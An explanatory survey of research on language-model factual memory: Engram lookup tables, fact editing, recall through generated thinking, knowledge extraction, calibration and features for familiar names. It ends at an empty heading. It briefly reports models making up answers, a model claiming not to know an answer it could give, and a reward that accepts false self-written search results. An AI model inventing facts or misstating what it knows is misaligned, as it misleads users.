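DeepSeek built Engram into DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 196 billion Engram parameters beside a backbone of 552 billion. The second and fifteenth of its 40 layers each read from a memory module. Each module has 24 tables, eight each for n-grams of two, three and four tokens, and each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers. DeepSeek dropped the correction from nearby positions because its benefit did not justify the added complexity.

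In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded the gates inside this model for the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?" The answer is Anthony Burgess. The model splits the unusual word "Pianoplayers" into three tokens, "Pian", "opl" and "ayers".

At the token "The", the two-token n-gram is "of The", which normalises to "of the". Chen and colleagues counted how often each row was looked up in a sample of 115 million tokens, and the count for the rows read here was about half a million. The gate was only 0.035, so hardly anything from the table entered the network.

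At "Pian", the first of the next three tokens, the n-grams are "the pian", "of the pian" and "author of the pian". By "ayers", the last of the three, the longest n-gram covers the whole title. The two-token rows for these positions had come up at most 15 times in the sample, but their gates were the largest in the question, between 0.20 and 0.26. At each position, the layer joins the 24 rows into a vector of 6,144 numbers and uses it to compute the value it adds to its activations. The later layers work with the result, and the model answers "Anthony Burgess".

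Chen and colleagues then compressed the tables to about one bit per number, and the model answered "Ellen Gilchrist". When they set the tables to zero, its score on PopQA, the test about obscure subjects, fell from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers were still well formed but factually wrong.

The pattern in the Burgess question is common. Across 4,000 PopQA questions, 32% of the two-token lookups in the second layer went to rows that appeared more than 1,000 times in the sample, but those rows made up only an estimated 3.8% of what the lookups contributed. Rows that never appeared in the sample received 14% of the lookups and made up an estimated 23% of the contribution. The estimates combine the gate with the size of the row. A table like this seems to matter most for names that the rest of the network was rarely trained on.

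### Does the table add knowledge?

The parameters given to Engram could be used elsewhere in the model, so Cheng and colleagues compared it with another use for them, a mixture of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many alternative networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the model's parameters are therefore inactive for any given token and add almost no computation.

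The Engram model had 55 such experts per layer, compared with 72 in the comparison model, and the freed parameters were used for a 5.7-billion-parameter memory. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

| Test | What it covers | Mixture of experts | With Engram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 |
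| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA | Facts about obscure subjects | 19.2 | 19.4 |

The gain was 3.0 points on MMLU and 3.4 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test. The paper's abstract gives the MMLU-Redux figure as the gain on MMLU.

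Surprisingly, the gain was largest on reasoning (5.0 points on BBH) and almost zero on obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues think the table means the early layers don't have to assemble names and set phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else. In support, they found that activations at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

Yet the model's factual recall does depend on the table. When Cheng and colleagues switched the table off in the trained model, the model kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests, but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the prompt. The two results are consistent if the table mostly stores facts that the comparison model stored in its experts. Switching the table off probably also exaggerates how much it stores, because the rest of the network had never trained without it.

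Cheng and colleagues trained smaller models of 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters and varied how many of the inactive parameters went to the table. The best share was 20 to 25% at both sizes. In the larger models, that share lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, or less than 1%. Models with about 60% in the table did roughly as well as those without a table, and models with more than that did worse. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the table has about 26% of all parameters, close to the recommended share.

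A model can also learn to make almost no use of its table. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the models Logos and Praxis, describes n-gram tables of 1.8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training, the average gate value was at most 0.0141, so the developers removed the tables before release. They suspect that the lookup was redundant because the first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens. *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* (2026) tested the design in image generation and also found that the table's contents contributed little. Every version with Engram produced slightly worse images than the model without it.

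### What an engineer can inspect

An Engram table is easier to inspect than ordinary weights because anyone with the model can compute which rows a phrase leads to and read the gate's value at each token. The developers of Logos and Praxis discovered from the gate values that their tables did almost nothing.

The content of a row is much harder to read. A Co-LMLM entry returns text, such as "21 May 1925". A row in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a list of 256 numbers, with no text stating that Burgess wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The numbers have an effect only after the model joins them with 23 other rows and passes the result through a learned matrix.

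The table is also organised by wording, not by subject. Rows for "the pianoplayers" can help with a question that contains the title, but a question that calls the book "Burgess's 1986 novel" leads to other rows. No row or group of rows contains everything about Burgess, and "Burgess" and "the author of A Clockwork Orange" share no n-gram.

Finally, different n-grams can share a row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 99,000 distinct tokens after normalising, which makes 9.8 billion possible pairs for 16 million rows, or about 600 pairs per row. Most of these pairs never occur in real text, and two n-grams that collide in one table will rarely collide in the other seven as well. But *TF-Engram* (2026) points out that a row shared by unrelated phrases can become an ambiguous mixture of them. An engineer could hash a long list of phrases to find which ones map to a given row and so might have shaped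 it, but this wouldn't reveal what the row encodes.

The gate is an unreliable form of the "no entry" signal that a standard model lacks. A hash function always returns some row, even for a name that never appeared in training, so a small gate is the only sign that the row is of no use. But a large gate doesn't mean that the row is right. In the compressed copy of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the gates were almost identical to the originals (correlation of at least 0.989), although the copy got more facts wrong. The gate also varies with the context. In the fifteenth layer, one row for "a good" had a total gate strength (the sum of squared gates) of 0.0456 in "key to a good holiday" and 0.0008 in "there is a good and clear reason".

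### Writing facts into the table

It would be natural to conclude that nobody can edit such a table either. Two sets of experiments show that people can, within limits.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) describes a way for an assistant to remember facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's doctor. Li trained four small Engram models, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters. To store a fact, the method computes which rows, about 16 in all, are looked up by the words that should trigger it, such as "My favorite spice is". It then adjusts the numbers in those rows until the model continues with the right answer, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

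In a test with 16 facts, writing a fact raised the gate at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99, while the activations at every other position in the sentence stayed exactly the same. An adapter can't do this because it changes the computation for every text. When Li stored users' facts in adapters, the model became much worse at predicting unrelated text for 17 of 20 users. Its predictions hardly changed for any of the 20 when the facts were stored in Engram rows.

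The rows were hard to read even in this experiment, where Li knew what each row was for. He compared what a row contributed with the model's output vector for the answer word. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.59 for rows made by a simple formula but only 0.16 to 0.18 for the rows that recalled facts better.

The method has several weaknesses:

- **Rewording.** A fact stored under "My favorite spice is" doesn't come up after "I love the spice". Li got 96.9% of reworded prompts right, but only by storing the fact separately under each wording he expected.
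- **Crowding.** When one user had 1,000 facts, the model's first choice was right for only 35% of them. The table had plenty of room. Li traced the problem to rows interfering with each other when many are active in the same text.
- **Second steps.** Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked where the user's doctor works. The model recalled 99.2% of the single facts. It answered 90.6% of the two-step questions that happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 12.9% of those that didn't.

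The last weakness arises because the question about the doctor's workplace doesn't contain "Patel", so it never leads to the rows that store where Patel works. A shared adapter trained to reason over facts helped with indirect questions in general. Combined with the stored rows, it answered about 41% of them correctly, while a separate adapter per user answered 7%.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts that a much larger model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, already held. The model has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Its design is related to Engram's but simpler. It averages the retrieved vectors into the input and has no gate.

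For each fact, the method has the model write four rewordings of the prompt. It then searches for a change to the retrieved memory that makes the new answer likely in all of them. The last step spreads this change over the n-grams involved. Let $A$ be a matrix that records which wording uses which n-gram, $B$ the changes that the wordings need, and $U$ the updates to the n-grams, with one row $u_j$ for each. The method picks the $U$ that minimises

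$$\lVert AU - B\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the updates add up to the needed changes. The second keeps the updates small, with a larger penalty $\lambda_j$ for short or common n-grams because many unrelated texts also use them.

After 2,000 edits, the model ranked the new answer above the old one for 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rewordings it hadn't seen. Without the four generated rewordings, its score on unseen rewordings was 75.0%. On prompts about other subjects, it ranked the correct answer higher 85.2% of the time, down from 86.8%. These tests compare two given answers, which is easier than producing the new one.

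The model again did poorly on questions that needed a second step. In one case, Cai and colleagues edited entries so that the football coach Fernando Santos became a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the British head of state, then asked who heads the country of which Santos is a citizen. The model got 9.5% of such questions right when it had to answer directly and 36.9% when it could write out its reasoning first, the best result of any method they tried. Written reasoning helps because it can supply words missing from the question. Once the model has written "United Kingdom", the next lookup can find the edited entry. With four steps, accuracy fell to 15.1%, even though a question counted as correct if the model got any one of its several phrasings right.

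Cai and colleagues also checked that the new answers came from the edits. They switched off each fact's updates, fewer than five on average. Of 5,850 prompts that had worked, 5,228 then failed. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates made none of the prompts fail. This is a strong result by the standard of causal dependence, but it applies only to facts they had inserted themselves. They kept their updates in a separate list indexed by the exact n-gram, which rules out collisions and leaves the original hashed tables unchanged. Finding and deleting a fact that a model learned during training would be harder, because nobody has a record of which rows store it.

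### The model cannot describe its own table

An engineer does all of this inspection and editing from outside the model, by computing row numbers, reading gates and changing entries. The model only receives a vector that the layer has already added to its activations, with no row number or source. It can't list the table's rows or request the rows for a phrase that isn't in the text. Later layers might learn to treat a large contribution from the table as a sign that a name is familiar, but neither Engram nor the editing methods train a model to report this.

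If a user asked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash what its table holds about Anthony Burgess, the model would retrieve the same rows as for any other mention of his name and write about him in the same way.

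## Searching one's own weights by generating text

Most language models have neither a readable database nor a built-in lookup table, but they can still search their weights by writing. Every token a model writes becomes part of its input, so a name or fact it has just produced can trigger recall of another.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, give an example with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". When it could write some text before answering, it listed the kings and correctly answered Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues then took the facts from that text, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the model the rest. It answered correctly again, even though it wasn't allowed to write anything first. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of the same length,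 it named the seventh king.

The names of the other kings probably explain the difference. Geva and colleagues found that a name in the text leads a model's early layers to load information about that person. The question about Nepal contains no king's name, while the list supplies nine and an obvious place for a tenth.

Researchers use "thinking" or "reasoning" to mean the text a model writes before its final answer. Many recent models write this text by default, and in some of them a user can switch it off.

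### Counting successes over many attempts

Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get a different answer each time. The measure pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, researchers collect $K$ answers to each of $N$ questions, count the correct ones ($C_i$ for question $i$), and compute

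$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1-\frac{\binom{K-C_i}{k}}{\binom{K}{k}}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $K$ are all wrong.

Suppose a model answers questions A and B ten times each, and gets A right twice and B never. For $k=1$, A scores $1-8/10=0.2$ and B scores 0, so pass@1 is 10%. For $k=5$, there are 252 ways to draw five of the ten answers to A, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so A scores $1-56/252$, or about 0.78, and pass@5 is 39%. For $k=10$, pass@10 is 50%.

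A high pass@k can overstate what a model knows. A model that guesses evenly among twenty plausible answers, one of them correct, has a 64% chance of giving the correct one at least once in twenty attempts. Someone also has to know the right answer to pick it out, so a user who asks a question 100 times gets little benefit from a high pass@100.

The measure can also be too low. *Inside-Out* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compares the knowledge inside a model with what its answers express, and calls the difference hidden knowledge. In an extreme case, the internal measure showed perfect knowledge of the answer, but the model was very unlikely to write it even once in repeated attempts.

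### Facts that a model holds but cannot recall

A model can answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases without looking inside any model. The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test whether a model has encoded it, Calderon and colleagues show the model the opening of the Wikipedia article. The passage gives the band's genre, city, founding year and three other founders, then stops just before Paterson's name, and the model has to continue the sentence. In a variant, the passage ends with a question asking for the bassist's name.

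To test recall, Calderon and colleagues ask four questions without the passage. They ask for the bassist in two different wordings, then use two reverse questions to ask which band Paterson formed with the others. A model answers every question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are right. They call a fact encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks with the passage, and known only if the model passes all four questions without it. They always test encoding with thinking off, so that the model has less chance to work out an answer it hasn't stored.

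The table shows the results for six of the models, as percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Encoded but not recalled directly | Encoded but not recalled even with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 |

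Calderon and colleagues report that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encode 95–98% of facts. These models fail to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, and 11–12% even with thinking. GPT-5.2, although newer than GPT-5, falls outside all three ranges. Among the Gemma models, larger size mainly helped with storage. The 27-billion-parameter model encoded over five times as many facts as the smallest one, but it also had three times as many encoded facts that it couldn't recall directly.

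Obscure facts are harder to recall even when a model has encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

Recall also depends on the direction of the question. A model trained on sentences like "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B. Researchers call this the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the Wikipedia text, compared with 74% in reverse. Thinking narrowed this gap from 9 points to 2.

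In multiple-choice tests, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones for any of the models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models hold the association in both directions and only fail to recall it. But a model that had stored the fact in only one direction might also do well, because it could start from "Love and Money" in the answer options and go from the band to its bassist, which is the direction it learned.

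### Does the test count too many facts as encoded?

The gap between encoding and recall depends partly on the scoring. A model needs to pass only one of two tasks to count as having encoded a fact, but all four questions to count as recalling it. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing any question, with or without the passage, and the results were independent. The scoring alone would then produce a large gap, because the model would pass at least one of two tasks 96% of the time and all four questions only 41% of the time. Results for the same fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but some of the measured gap probably comes from the scoring.

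It can't explain all the failures. GPT-5 passes on 82.9% of its encoded facts when only the two direct questions are counted, so about 17% fail even this easier test.

The passage is a more serious concern because a capable model may infer the missing name or place from it. It averages 116 words, all about the right subject. Calderon and colleagues excluded facts that seemed easy to guess. They also found that the strongest models still encode nearly all the facts when they have to be right almost every time, which rules out lucky sampling but not a consistent, well-informed guess. Gemma 3 1B passed for only 14.3% of facts, so a weak model can infer few answers from the passage alone, but a strong model might infer many. Passages about events after a model's training data ends could measure this, since any right answer would have to be a guess.

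So 95–98% is better read as an upper estimate for fairly prominent Wikipedia facts. The failures of recall are better established, because thinking fixes many of them. By thinking, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and less than 20% of those that weren't encoded.

### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps with problems that have several steps. Gekhman and colleagues tested what it does for simple questions, such as the name of a bassist. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking can be switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from how the model uses them. They collected up to 100 answers per question on two sets of 1,000 questions: SimpleQA Verified and a set of template questions about authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, chosen because the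 answers are hard to guess.

Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the gap between answering with and without thinking often widened as $k$ grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of $k$. If thinking only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should close over many attempts. Questions labelled complex gained no more than simple ones, though there were too few complex questions for a precise comparison.

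Gekhman and colleagues found two mechanisms in Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is extra computation. They replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the template questions. Using the phrase only once helped less. The filler carries no information, but each extra token gives the model another pass through its layers before it has to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens.

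With real thinking, accuracy on almost the same questions was 27.9% for a single attempt and 56.9% over many attempts. Surprisingly, filler provided most of the gain for a single attempt, but it fell clearly short of real thinking over many.

The other mechanism, seen in the Nepal example, is what Gekhman and colleagues call factual priming. They extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and did much better than filler of the same length. The list could still have contained hints. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer at all, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of filler.

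Because the model writes these facts itself, some are false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one, this time with web search. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the intermediate facts were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. On the template questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could explain much of this difference, because they lead to more false facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with false facts were still wrong more often, but the effect looked smaller. Even that comparison doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since an attempt that has already gone wrong may produce both. Proving it would require inserting a false fact to see whether the answer changes.

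Keeping only the attempts with correct facts would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the template questions. But the filter relies on the web search, so the model couldn't apply it using its weights alone.

### A model as its own search engine

If a model can prompt itself with useful facts, training might make it better at doing so. In *SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for Self-Search Reinforcement Learning, the model follows the routine of a search agent without a search engine. In one continuous text, it writes what it needs to find out, then a search query, then its own search results, and finally an answer.

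Before any training, Fan and colleagues measured how often a model gives the right answer at least once in many attempts. With 1,024 attempts per question (pass@1024), Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.2% on the general-knowledge test TriviaQA, nearly the same as the 81.4% of a 70-billion-parameter version. On Bamboogle, whose questions need two facts, it scored 87.2%, about two and a half times its score on one attempt. With that many attempts, some of these successes must be guesses. Taking the most common answer, which doesn't require knowing the right one, brought only marginal gains as the number of attempts grew, so frequency is a poor way to find the right answer among the attempts.

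Fan and colleagues then trained the models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the text follows the prescribed format:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{correct answer, correct format}\\ 0.9 & \text{correct answer, wrong format}\\ 0.1 & \text{wrong answer, correct format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer, wrong format}\end{cases}$$

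Another term keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Fan and colleagues also excluded the tokens of the self-written search results from the loss, which improved performance. The reward does not depend on whether those results are true, so a model can earn the full reward with false ones as long as the final answer is right.

The table gives the average score across six question-answering tests. All the versions in it are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to follow instructions.

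| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted to reason step by step | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Trained to reason, without the search format | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| ZeroSearch, with Google when tested | 28.5 | 41.5 |
| SSRL, no search engine | 35.2 | 43.1 |

ZeroSearch, an earlier method, trains a model with another language model that simulates the search engine. SSRL beat it in both columns without access to Google, but a version of ZeroSearch that started from the untuned 3B model came close, at 34.0.

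The second row is the more useful comparison. For the 8B model, ordinary training to reason accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, and the search format for the rest. For the 3B model, the format accounts for more than half. Some of the improvement over the first row may also come from learning to answer in the expected form, because the tests accept only exact matches.

Fan and colleagues also replaced the self-written results with real ones from a search engine or a local collection of texts. The 3B model's average rose to 41.9, and that of Qwen2.5 7B rose from 30.2 to 47.9. The 8B Llama did slightly worse. For most of the models they tried, searching the weights worked decently, but not as well as searching the web.

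### Listing everything a model knows

All these tests use questions chosen in advance, so they miss anything those questions don't cover. *Beyond Questions* (2026) instead scores what a model writes when asked for everything it knows about a subject. The GPTKB project applies the same idea to all of a model's knowledge.

The search starts with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model is prompted for facts about him in the form of triplets, like those in the LMLM's database. It then picks out the names in its answers, and each new name becomes a subject in turn. The choice of first subject hardly matters, because almost any subject leads quickly to widely connected ones such as New York and the Second World War.

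| Version | Model | Subjects | Triplets | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o mini | 2.9 million | 101 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 6.1 million | 100 million | $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 1.6 million | 38.4 million | $6,992 |

The totals aren't a reliable ranking of how much the models know, because the first run stopped at a preset depth and the procedure has changed since. A language model has no identifiers for the things it writes about, so early versions of the procedure could confuse the city of Munich with the film *Munich* and list one region twice under slightly different names. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) had the model compare each new name with existing entries and their descriptions. This reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million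 subjects and took 70 days. Of a sample of 1,000 subjects, 36.8% had no entry in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database.

The reported accuracy has risen, but it is hard to say by how much. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, had a language model check samples from GPTKB 1.5 against web pages and found 75% of the triplets true. For version 2.0, *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports 94.5% in a human check of 200 triplets and 92.8% in an automatic check of 1,000. The automatic check included a description of each subject, and the figure was 80.0% without them. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from making it clear which of several subjects with the same name a triplet is about.

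The lists are also inconsistent. Marriage is symmetric, yet version 1.5 included the reverse statement for only 16% of spouse triplets. When Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts, it gave the right name 9% of the time, gave nothing 13% of the time, and made up an answer otherwise. They take this as evidence that the model can't judge which relations are symmetric. The reversal curse explains the result at least as well, since many of these people probably appear in the training text only as somebody's husband or wife.

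Ghosh and colleagues also compared the list with what ChatGPT claimed about its own knowledge. ChatGPT gave no usable number when asked how many individual people it knows, while the list contains 1.2 million. It said it probably knows more men than women and more about Chinese subjects than Canadian ones, but the list suggests the opposite in both cases. However, the list is not a neutral count, because only about 22% of the people in it have a stated gender and all the prompts were in English.

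### Does the list ever end?

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether a model's list stops by itself, as a spreadsheet search does, when the topic is narrow enough. The topics were ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and a German stock index. With GPT-4.1 mini and English prompts, all 30 standard runs stopped by themselves. The Babylon runs took about three hours and produced roughly 1,670 names.

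Other runs didn't end on their own. In Italian, German and French, the same model kept producing slight variations on names it had already listed, and Giordano and Razniewski stopped it after 96 hours. In the same time, Llama 4 Scout produced 440,000 names, including modern institutions and invented database codes. A smaller model, Teuken, kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king, and each version counted as a new subject.

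Each run ends when the model stops producing new names, but the list may be incomplete, because another run produces names the first one missed. Giordano and Razniewski repeated the Babylon run ten times with identical settings and the randomness set to zero. The length of the list varied by only about 12%, but on average only a third of the combined names from any two runs appeared in both. The overlap was 41% for the sitcom and 51% for the stock index. Some of the mismatches are only differences in wording, and well-known subjects came up more reliably than obscure ones.

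*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the first GPTKB paper, treats its list as a lower bound on what the model knows, since a better prompt might bring out more. The false entries complicate this, because the model may have made them up while generating the list.

### Absence and origin

Generating text can't show that a fact is absent from a model's weights. A model that fails to name Love and Money's bassist may never have stored his name, or it may need the first paragraph of the article to produce it. The same limit applies when someone questions a model to confirm that a fact has been deleted. In their audit of the LMLM, Raeesi and Roed recovered almost no deleted facts with the database switched off, but they asked short questions and didn't supply the text around each fact. A longer cue might have recovered a few more.

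The wording of generated text also doesn't show whether the model recalled or invented it. Gemini's list of Nepalese kings would look the same if half the names were invented, and the search results an SSRL model writes for itself look like results from Google. The model's confidence in an answer may help distinguish recall from invention.

The prompt in *SOAR* (2026) has a search agent separate internal from external information and label which kind its answer rests on. The model generates this label the same way it generates the answer, so someone would have to check the label against a record of the actual searches. Even when "internal" is correct, a reader can't tell whether the model learned the statement from a document or made it up.

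## Telling whether one knows an answer

If a model could tell recall from invention, it could say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Besides having some facts and lacking others, it would need an internal signal, meaning activations that differ between recall and invention, and what it says would have to depend on that signal.

Any of these links can fail. A model may hold a fact and fail to recall it, as with the bassist of Love and Money. It may also deny knowing an answer it can give. In an informal experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly simplified the square root of 27 to 3√3. When instructed to act as a preschool student, it replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks.

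### Calibration

Suppose a model attaches a probability to each of its answers. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives a probability of 80%, about 80 should be correct. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A common summary sorts the answers into ten equal groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10} |c_b - a_b|$$

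Here $c_b$ is the average confidence in group $b$ and $a_b$ is the share of correct answers. ECE stands for expected calibration error.

A calibrated model's confidence may still not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and gives every answer 80% confidence, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to find the 20 mistakes. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model in this example would score 0.5 because all its answers are tied.

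### P(True) and P(IK)

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, the largest model's probabilities for the answer letters were well calibrated. But when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, accuracy and calibration got much worse, because the model was strongly biased against choosing that option.

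For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure called P(True). The model first answers the question, then gets a new prompt containing the question and that answer, and must say whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). Without worked examples in the prompt, it was usually close to 50% and of little use. With 20 examples, it became reasonably calibrated. On short-answer questions, showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped.

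P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is true. Estimating it means judging a claim about the world, and a model could judge another model's answer in the same way. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one.

Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. A question it got right 20 times went into the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and ten times labeled "I don't know". They then added a small component that turns the activations at the end of a question into P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, and trained it together with the rest of the model. Researchers read P(IK) from the network; the model doesn't state it in words. They also tried training the model to write a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and left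 that for later.

The table shows, as AUROC, how well P(IK) separated questions the 52-billion-parameter model could answer from those it couldn't. The broader training covered the first four subjects.

| Subject | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
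| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone carried over to every other subject, but only weakly to story completion and word problems. Calibration carried over less well. On story completion, the model gave every question a low probability, including those it could answer.

P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although training had used only bare questions. P(IK) therefore estimates whether the model can answer using any available source, including the prompt, rather than only what is stored in its weights.

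### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that was already in the model, rather than training one into it as Kadavath and colleagues did. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. These directions, called features, often correspond to something a person can recognise.

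Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for features that were active on one group and inactive on the other. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the made-up "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name.

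Anthropic researchers reported a related arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025. Features that mark the assistant's turn in a conversation directly activate features for "can't answer the question", and features for names in general activate an "unknown name" feature. Both are on by default, and features for familiar names or questions with known answers suppress them. If this is right, the model doesn't have to detect that it lacks a fact, because it declines unless something looks familiar. It could also invent an answer when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but it knows almost nothing else about the person.

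To test whether the features they had found affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B:

- **Causing refusal.** Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player.
- **Causing invention.** The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown. With the "known" feature strengthened, it made up an answer. Across the 100 questions, though, this feature reduced refusals only slightly.
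- **Removing the signal.** When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write the "unknown" feature, refusals fell sharply.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which its developers had not yet trained to decline questions. That later training seems to have used a signal the model already had.

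The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Strengthening it reduced later layers' attention to the name, including in the attention heads that normally extract facts about it.

Gemma's usable signal of unfamiliarity had much less influence on its explicit self-reports. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and changing the features behind the signal moved its answer only a little.

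Recognising a name is also a rough guide to which facts a model has stored. Lindsey points out that the mechanism for recognising a name appears to be separate from the ones that retrieve facts about it, so a model can use the recognition mechanism without introspecting on its own activations. But Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in an older Gemma chat model, that responds to the whole question and predicts wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73.

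### The Delegate Game

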